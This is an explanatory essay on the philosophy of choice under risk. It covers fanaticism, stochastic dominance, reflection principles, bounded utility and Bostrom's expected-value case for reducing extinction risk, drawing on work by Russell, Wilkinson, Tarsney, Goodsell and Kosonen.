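1. Adding the same fixed outcome to two prospects does not change which is better. This is Background Independence. If historians discovered that another million people had flourished in ancient Egypt, for instance, that should not affect which of two policies is better today.
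2. Suppose Fanaticism is false. Then some risky option, with a tiny chance of a prize, is no better than some modest good for certain, however large the prize. But given enough uncertainty about the Indus Valley, and a large enough prize, the risky option together with that background stochastically dominates the safe option together with the same background. So the risky option is better overall.
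3. Now imagine that researchers find out exactly how things went in the Indus Valley. The background becomes a fixed outcome, so by Background Independence the risky option is no better than the safe one. This is true whatever they find.

Step 2 is the surprising one, and it rests on a theorem by Christian Tarsney. Suppose the risky option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of its prize, and we want to know which option is likelier to bring the total value of the world up to a given target. The safe good makes a difference only if the background falls short of the target by no more than the size of that good. The prize makes a difference over a much wider range of shortfalls, but it arrives only one time in a thousand. The risky option is therefore at least as likely to reach the target if the background is at least 1,000 times as likely to fall in the wide range as in the narrow one. This condition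 holds for every target if the prize is large enough and the background's probabilities are sufficiently spread out over very good and very bad histories.

In a passage that Russell quotes, Wilkinson asks, "So why do the many years of research?" One already knows what one would conclude. Russell identifies the principle behind this as Negative Reflection: if one prospect is not better than another given any possible answer to a question, it is not better overall. (Each answer must have a positive probability.)

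### Reflection against Fanaticism

The trouble is that Negative Reflection and Stochastic Dominance together imply that Fanaticism is false. This is Russell's Theorem 6, and its proof resembles the story of Lin's two tickets:

1. Given Fanaticism, one can choose a sequence of outcomes that improves so fast that a 1/2ⁿ chance of the nth is better than the previous one for certain.
2. Let gamble X give the nth outcome if coin A first lands heads on flip n. X is better than every outcome in the sequence, which makes it an improper prospect.
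3. Let gamble Y use an independent coin, B, and give the outcome one place further along. Y stochastically dominates X, so Y is better.
4. As in that story, the unresolved gamble X is better than Y given any result of coin B. By Negative Reflection, Y is therefore not better than X, which contradicts step 3.

For someone who counts every life equally, X could create 2, 4, 8, ... lives, and Y could create 4, 8, 16, ... lives. The premises of the Indus Valley argument therefore cannot all be true, because together they imply a conclusion that two of them contradict.

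Russell also has a smaller objection, for people who think some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose neither a wilderness hike nor a one-person show is better than the other, and adding a free sticker to either doesn't change this. One gamble gives the hike and a sticker on heads, and the show on tails. Another gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. By Stochastic Dominance, the gamble with the sticker is better. But it isn't better given heads or given tails, so by Negative Reflection it isn't better overall. Russell prefers to deny that outcomes are ever incomparable.

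Those who disagree with him can switch to Positive Reflection, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another given every answer, it is at least as good overall. This permits incomparability, but together with Stochastic Dominance it still rules out Fanaticism, by essentially the same proof. Russell thinks both principles have much in their favour, for reasons like those supporting the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

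### A way back, and four options

Russell then tries to rebuild Wilkinson's argument with Savage's finite Sure Thing Principle, which is consistent with Fanaticism. In Theorem 7, he combines this principle with Background Independence and Compensation, including a version of Compensation in which bad outcomes elsewhere offset good ones here. He also assumes that gambles with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good, and that a fair coin toss between a good outcome and a bad one is good, bad or neutral. Together these premises imply that positive or negative Fanaticism is true.

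Suppose, for example, that n happy lives have a utility of −1/2ⁿ. Zero lives have utility −1, one has −1/2, two have −1/4, and the ceiling is 0. One happy life for certain is better than a coin toss between none and two, which has an expected utility of −5/8. By Background Independence, subtracting any fixed amount from every outcome must leave this risk aversion unchanged. The same scale must therefore extend to unhappy lives, with −2 for one, −4 for two and −1,024 for ten, and it has no floor. The ceiling prevents positive Fanaticism, but the lack of a floor leads to Negative Fanaticism. On this scale, a one-in-a-million risk of 20 unhappy lives is worse than one unhappy life for certain.

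Taking Stochastic Dominance for granted, Russell lists four options:

1. Accept Positive or Negative Reflection, and reject Fanaticism. One must then give up either Background Independence or Compensation. Without Background Independence, even known facts about distant places can affect which option is better here. Without Compensation, part of the universe can run out of room for more value.
2. Reject both Reflection principles but keep the ordinary Sure Thing Principle. This seems arbitrary, because the arguments for them are so similar. One must also still give up Background Independence or Compensation, or else accept some form of Fanaticism.
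3. Reject the ordinary Sure Thing Principle too, perhaps by giving extra weight to bad results or discounting small probabilities. Foreseeable regret and unwelcome information then occur even in simple finite cases, and Fanaticism remains an open question.
4. Deny that a coin toss between a good and a bad outcome must be good, bad or neutral. Tarsney's theory does this, at the cost of making a great many prospects incomparable, including fanatical gambles and their safe alternatives.

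Russell writes, "All of these options are strange," and doesn't choose between them, but he thinks Fanaticism has lost much of its appeal. Totalism with expected value cannot satisfy Separability or Reflection in general, though it looked simple and principled when people considered only finite cases. Some theories that reject Fanaticism can satisfy both.

### Wilkinson's reply

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, concedes that Separability fails in general and proposes a different restriction. The background must be probabilistically independent of both options, so learning how an option turned out would reveal nothing about the background. Russell's lotteries don't meet this condition, because the same coins determine what happens in both galaxies. Since the Indus Valley background does meet it, and the risky option is better with that background, the restricted principle implies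 that the risky option is also better without it, and Fanaticism follows.

Wilkinson correctly believes, but doesn't prove, that his principle is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and Fanaticism. Suppose we rank one gamble above another whenever adding some independent background to both would make the first stochastically dominate the second. Adding further independent backgrounds never reverses such a ranking, and the rule satisfies all three principles, although it leaves some gambles unranked.

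Wilkinson still needs a reason to accept the restricted principle but not the full one. He cannot appeal to the Countable Sure Thing Principle, since it rules out Fanaticism. He proposes a weaker principle, which applies to a question only if every answer leaves the same pair of options with all their values shifted by a constant. If one option is better given every answer to such a question, it is better overall. Discoveries about the Indus Valley meet this condition, because each adds the same amount to both options. News about coin B does not, because its possible results compare an unresolved gamble with successively better outcomes.

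This defends the Reflection step and removes the contradiction. There is also a reason for the restriction, since repeating one comparison at different levels is simpler than combining infinitely many different comparisons. But much of the original argument's force came from how odd it is to ignore a judgement that one is certain to reach after doing the research. Anyone who accepts Fanaticism and Stochastic Dominance has to ignore such a judgement about gambles X and Y, so the oddity can hardly count decisively against Fanaticism's opponents.

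Background Independence gets less support. Wilkinson argues that betterness depends on differences in value, not absolute levels, but someone whose utility flattens out as the world's total value rises thinks the level does matter. He also objects to Russell's finite restriction because it would let today's choices depend on whether Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. His own restriction has a similar gap, because it doesn't apply when our uncertainty about distant galaxies is linked to uncertainty about our own future, as it would be if both depended on how often civilisations survive.

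The restricted principle also implies much more than Fanaticism. As Wilkinson acknowledges, together with Stochastic Dominance it implies almost every verdict of expected value theory, which leaves hardly any room for caution even at ordinary odds. For example, if every life saved has equal value, a coin toss between saving 21 people and saving nobody must be better than saving 10 for certain.

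## A tiny chance of an astronomically valuable future

The best-known practical argument from a tiny chance of an enormous good is about human extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom regards this as a conservative figure, since it leaves out settling space and running minds on computers. He then considers lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 10⁸:

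10¹⁶ lives × 1/10⁸ = 10⁸ lives

So this tiny reduction is worth a hundred million lives in expectation, a hundred times as much as saving a million people for certain. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among the most important things we can do, often argue this way.

Bostrom's sum is finite, and none of Russell and Isaacs's theorems shows that it is incoherent. Someone could count every life equally up to 10²⁰ lives, then give each further life less weight, so that total utility approaches a ceiling. This person would satisfy Countable Independence and still agree with Bostrom. One can dispute Bostrom's numbers or deny that it is good to create future people, but neither objection relies on the theorems.

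Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes a larger calculation by Bostrom as an example of reasoning that many people find fanatical. Bostrom gives an estimate of 10⁵² future digital lives a 1% chance of being correct, and considers lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He says this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, but the argument works equally well with either figure.

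### A future with no upper limit

Bostrom uses 10¹⁶ lives as a lower bound, and nobody should be certain of a single number. Suppose that, if humanity avoids extinction, you give probability 1/2 to a future of 2 × 10¹⁶ lives, 1/4 to 4 × 10¹⁶, and in general 1/2ⁿ to 2ⁿ × 10¹⁶. This is the St Petersburg gamble again, with lives as the prizes. Each possible future contains finitely many lives, but each adds 10¹⁶ to the expected total, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the expected total is infinite.

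Comparing expected totals no longer ranks your options. Humanity has some chance of surviving whatever you do, so the expected total is infinite whether you cut the risk of extinction, give to a malaria charity instead, or even make extinction slightly more likely.

The result depends on how fast the probabilities fall. If they were 3/4ⁿ instead of 1/2ⁿ, the expected total would be 3 × 10¹⁶. But if you gave the 1/2ⁿ forecast even a 1% chance of being right, the total would be infinite again, because 1% of infinity is still infinite.

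Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg gamble on the grounds that anyone who offers it is lying about the size of their bank. Goodsell replies that nobody has to guarantee the prizes. The chance of receiving the prize can shrink as the prize grows, and the expectation still diverges if that chance shrinks slowly enough. To rule out a divergent expectation when the prizes are happy lives, Jeffrey would need some reason to think that the probability of a population falls fast enough as its size grows. Goodsell thinks it rather optimistic to draw such conclusions about the physical world from decision theory.

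Frank Hong and Martin Smith argue instead that we always know some upper limit on what could happen, and that whatever we know has probability 1. On their view, you may know in advance that a fair coin won't land heads a hundred times in a row. Goodsell replies with the example of a dart thrown at a board. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, you can divide the board into infinitely many regions that each have some chance of being hit. A gamble could then offer a prize for each region in inverse proportion to that region's probability, and the gamble's expectation would diverge.

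Ordinary arithmetic about chances also fails with the open-ended forecast. Someone who counts every life equally should normally be indifferent to playing double or nothing with the future on a fair coin flip. Under this forecast, the bet gives a 1/2 chance of no lives, a 1/4 chance of 4 × 10¹⁶, a 1/8 chance of 8 × 10¹⁶, and so on. The original future has the same chances of 4 × 10¹⁶, 8 × 10¹⁶ and the rest, but a 1/2 chance of 2 × 10¹⁶ lives instead of none, so by Stochastic Dominance she must refuse the bet.

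### Comparing options state by state

Even if two totals are infinite, the difference between them may not be. Colyvan's method, which ranked a St Petersburg ticket below the same ticket with a dollar added, looks only at the difference in each state. Applied to the open-ended forecast, it gives these results:

| Choice | Differences between the options | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Save a million people, or do nothing | 10⁶ lives in every state | Saving them is better by exactly 10⁶ lives |
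| Cut extinction risk by 1 in 10⁸, or save a million people | The cut gains 10⁸ expected lives for each possible size of the future, and loses 10⁶ in all | The cut is infinitely better |
| Cut pandemic risk by 2 in 10⁸, or asteroid risk by 1 in 10⁸ | Infinite expected gains in some states and infinite expected losses in others | None |

The first verdict is a real improvement, since comparing totals could not even rank saving a million people above doing nothing. The second is a problem, because by the same reasoning a cut of 1 in 10⁸⁰ would also be infinitely better than saving a million people, or any other number, so the size of the reduction no longer matters. In the third case the method gives no verdict, although the pandemic programme is clearly better. It gives humanity a better chance of the same futures, so it wins by Stochastic Dominance.

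*How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* amends Colyvan and Hájek's later version of the theory so that it extends expected utility theory without changing its existing verdicts. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne take a more radical approach to gambles without finite expectations and give up the assumption that two gambles are equally good if they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

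One of Goodsell's examples helps to explain why anyone would do this. Someone tosses a coin repeatedly. Ticket one pays 2ⁿ if the first tails comes on toss n, and ticket two does the same but starts counting from the second toss. Suppose you learn that ticket two pays 2ⁿ. Ticket one then pays 2 if the opening toss was tails and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it was heads. Its average payout is 2ⁿ + 1, which is one more than ticket two pays, whatever n is. Yet the two tickets have the same probability of paying each prize.

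Lauwers and Vallentyne deny that these tickets are equally good, a position that Russell found untenable when the prizes are lives.

Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* (2024) keeps the tickets equal and utility unbounded, but gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle. He proves consistency by comparing expectations under a rising cap, and this method ranks all three pairs in the table. It correctly ranks the pandemic programme first, but it also ranks any cut in extinction risk, however small, above any number of lives saved for certain. A longtermist who adopts his theory has to accept losses like Lin's taxi fare. If her forecast is open-ended, she also can no longer say that a reduction in risk is too small to be worth a million lives.

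She would also need separate support for some natural assumptions. For example, Goodsell's axioms don't imply that adding the same amount of value to every outcome of two gambles leaves their ranking unchanged, though he proves that this principle is consistent with them.

### How high is the ceiling?

An upper limit on utility makes every expectation finite, but it doesn't settle whether Bostrom's gamble is worth taking. To illustrate, let the utility of adding N lives be

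u(N) = N / (N + K)

This rises towards a ceiling of 1 as N grows, and is halfway there when N = K. The formula makes it easy to vary the number of lives at which the ceiling starts to matter, though nobody has proposed it as the true value of lives. Saving a million people has utility 10⁶ / (10⁶ + K), and a 1-in-10⁸ chance of 10¹⁶ lives has expected utility 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ / (10¹⁶ + K).

| K | Saving a million for certain | 1-in-10⁸ chance of 10¹⁶ lives | Better option |
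|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | about 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁸ | The sure million |
| 10¹⁵ | about 10⁻⁹ | about 9 × 10⁻⁹ | The gamble |

The two options are equally good when K is about 10¹⁴. All these versions satisfy Countable Independence and Limitedness, so Russell and Isaacs's argument gives no reason to prefer one to another. A longtermist can accept everything they say about infinite gambles and still choose a high ceiling.

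Even a high ceiling on utility rules out the most extreme gambles. A chance p of any future, however large, has an expected utility below p. So with K at 10¹⁵, no future could justify giving up the sure million for a chance below about one in a billion. The chance of success in Bostrom's larger calculation is only 1 in 10²², far below that threshold.

Discounting future lives, which Russell mentions as one way to limit value, sets a much lower ceiling. Suppose the population stays at a billion and each year counts for 1% less than the year before. The whole future then counts for no more than a hundred undiscounted years, or a billion lives of a hundred years each. A 1-in-10⁸ chance of saving it is worth at most ten lives. But this low ceiling comes entirely from the discount rate, and one would need a moral reason to count people for less because they live later.

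The formula also ignores everything except the lives an option adds. Tarsney argues that we should care about how well things turn out, not the difference we make. In real life, humanity has a middling chance of surviving even if we do nothing, and a good project raises that chance slightly.

For someone with bounded utility, this can reverse the answer. Suppose the same formula applies to the total number of future lives, with K at 10¹², the value at which the sure million was easily the better choice before. Suppose also that early extinction would leave no future lives except the million people saved. If humanity survives, there will be 10¹⁶ lives anyway, so utility is near its ceiling and another million adds almost nothing. The sure million is therefore worth about 10⁻⁶ times the probability of extinction, while the reduction in risk is still worth about 10⁻⁸. So the gamble is better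 whenever the probability of extinction is below about 1%.

Tarsney makes the general point that people with bounded utility who expect a very good future may care more about a tiny cut in an already small risk than about a sure benefit. This is odd because people often propose bounding utility to avoid fanaticism.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Perhaps we should ignore any chance as small as 1 in 10⁸. Petra Kosonen examined proposals of this kind in her 2022 thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. The simplest ignores every state whose probability falls below some threshold, but its answer depends on how finely one divides up the states. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, for example, a 1% risk of extinction counts if one treats it as a single risk but is ignored if one splits it into a thousand risks of 1 in 100,000.

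Tail discounting, which Kosonen discusses but doesn't endorse, avoids this problem. It ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, say 0.01%. In the open-ended forecast, this means treating any future larger than 2¹⁴ × 10¹⁶ lives as if it were that size. The expected total is then finite, at 1.5 × 10¹⁷ lives.

But that figure is fifteen times Bostrom's, so it strengthens the case for reducing extinction risk. Tail discounting still counts the reduction, because lowering the risk from 50% to very slightly less changes the middle of the range, not the ends. Tarsney notes that in such a case tail discounting is just as fanatical as ordinary expected value, and credits Kosonen with many of the same observations.

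Small risks also add up. If a society ignores a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe on each of 10,000 independent occasions, it has a 63% chance of suffering at least one catastrophe.

### Fanaticism as an option

Ceilings and discounts may both fail to deliver what opponents of fanaticism want. Tarsney proves that no view can deliver it without giving up some very weak principles. He tests the view that some improvement is so large, and some probability so small, that one must always prefer the sure improvement to shifting that much probability from a bad outcome to a good one.

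To keep the example small, suppose the probability is 1/3 and there are three equally likely states. The numbers below show only the order of the outcomes, with higher numbers better.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P₁ | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Going from P₀ to P₁ improves two states by one step and makes the third much worse. We can also describe this as a sure improvement of one step in return for a 1/3 smaller chance of a very good outcome, so the anti-fanatic must prefer P₁. For the same reason, she must prefer P₂ to P₁ and P₃ to P₂. But P₃ is worse than P₀ in every state, so her preferences form a cycle.

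A realistic threshold makes the cycle much longer. If someone ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, her preferences need not form a cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, and Tarsney grants that it would be hard to exploit her. He still considers the cycle a serious problem, but it is hard to see what else she could deny, because the proof's only other assumptions are that every outcome could be at least slightly better and that one should prefer the better of two certain outcomes.

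Tarsney thinks rationality may require neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences, and that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some pairs of options unranked. Such a person could swap P₀ for P₁ and P₁ for P₂, treat each choice as settling her preference between the two options, and then refuse P₃ because she already prefers P₀ to it. She can behave like an anti-fanatic for a very long time before she can no longer do so consistently.

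This lets one donor decline Bostrom's gamble and another accept it without either being irrational, but it gives little help to a donor who wants to know which to choose. Tarsney also says he hasn't answered the existing arguments for fanaticism.

In earlier work, which Russell describes, Tarsney defended the more austere view that Stochastic Dominance is the only principle of rational choice under risk. Uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make this view demanding, even though it sounds even more permissive, for the same reason that Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument relies on. Suppose Bostrom's project has a 1-in-10⁸ chance of adding 10¹⁶ lives, independent of everything else. Suppose also that what happens elsewhere could be very good or very bad, and that the probability halves with every further 10¹⁴ lives' worth of good or bad. Then the project stochastically dominates saving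 a million people, so one must choose it. If the probability halves every 10¹³ lives instead, neither option dominates and one may choose either. On this view, how much a charity should do about extinction depends partly on how uncertain it is about the value of what happens in other galaxies.

### Does utilitarianism survive?

*Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a stronger conclusion from the theorems. It repeats Russell and Isaacs's argument that unbounded utility leads to foreseeable losses. A bounded utility function would be rational, but according to the post it would undermine utilitarianism in another way. Such a function cannot satisfy Impartiality (it doesn't matter who has a given life or where) together with either Separability or Anteriority. Anteriority implies that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible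 person the same chances of the same levels of welfare.

People use principles like these to argue for utilitarianism. John Harsanyi's influential 1955 argument relies on a stronger version of Anteriority, which says that society should prefer whatever gives everyone better prospects. Goodsell proves that Anteriority conflicts with very weak principles of decision theory if there are infinitely many possible people, and he warns against using principles like Anteriority to support utilitarianism or unbounded utility.

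The post is right that this weakens the case for utilitarianism, but a view can be true even if some popular arguments for it fail. Harsanyi considered a fixed, finite population, and if each person's utility has a ceiling, so does the total. The theorems on infinite gambles don't threaten his argument in that case, but they do threaten its extension to populations or lifespans without limit. Longtermists need some extension of that kind to reason about an open-ended future.

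Russell's verdict is milder than the forum post's. He thinks that expectational totalism, which combines total welfare with expected value, is still a consistent option, and that Fanaticism is too. But the theory leaves many infinite cases undecided, and extending it to them requires weakening the principles that made it attractive. He therefore thinks it has lost the boldness and tidiness that once set it apart from its rivals.

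He writes that he doesn't know whether Fanaticism is true, but he thinks the question still matters. There are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like, and some are very good or very bad. A donor can already choose between preventing thousands of cases of malaria and very slightly lowering the risk of an extreme catastrophe from climate change, artificial intelligence or a pandemic.
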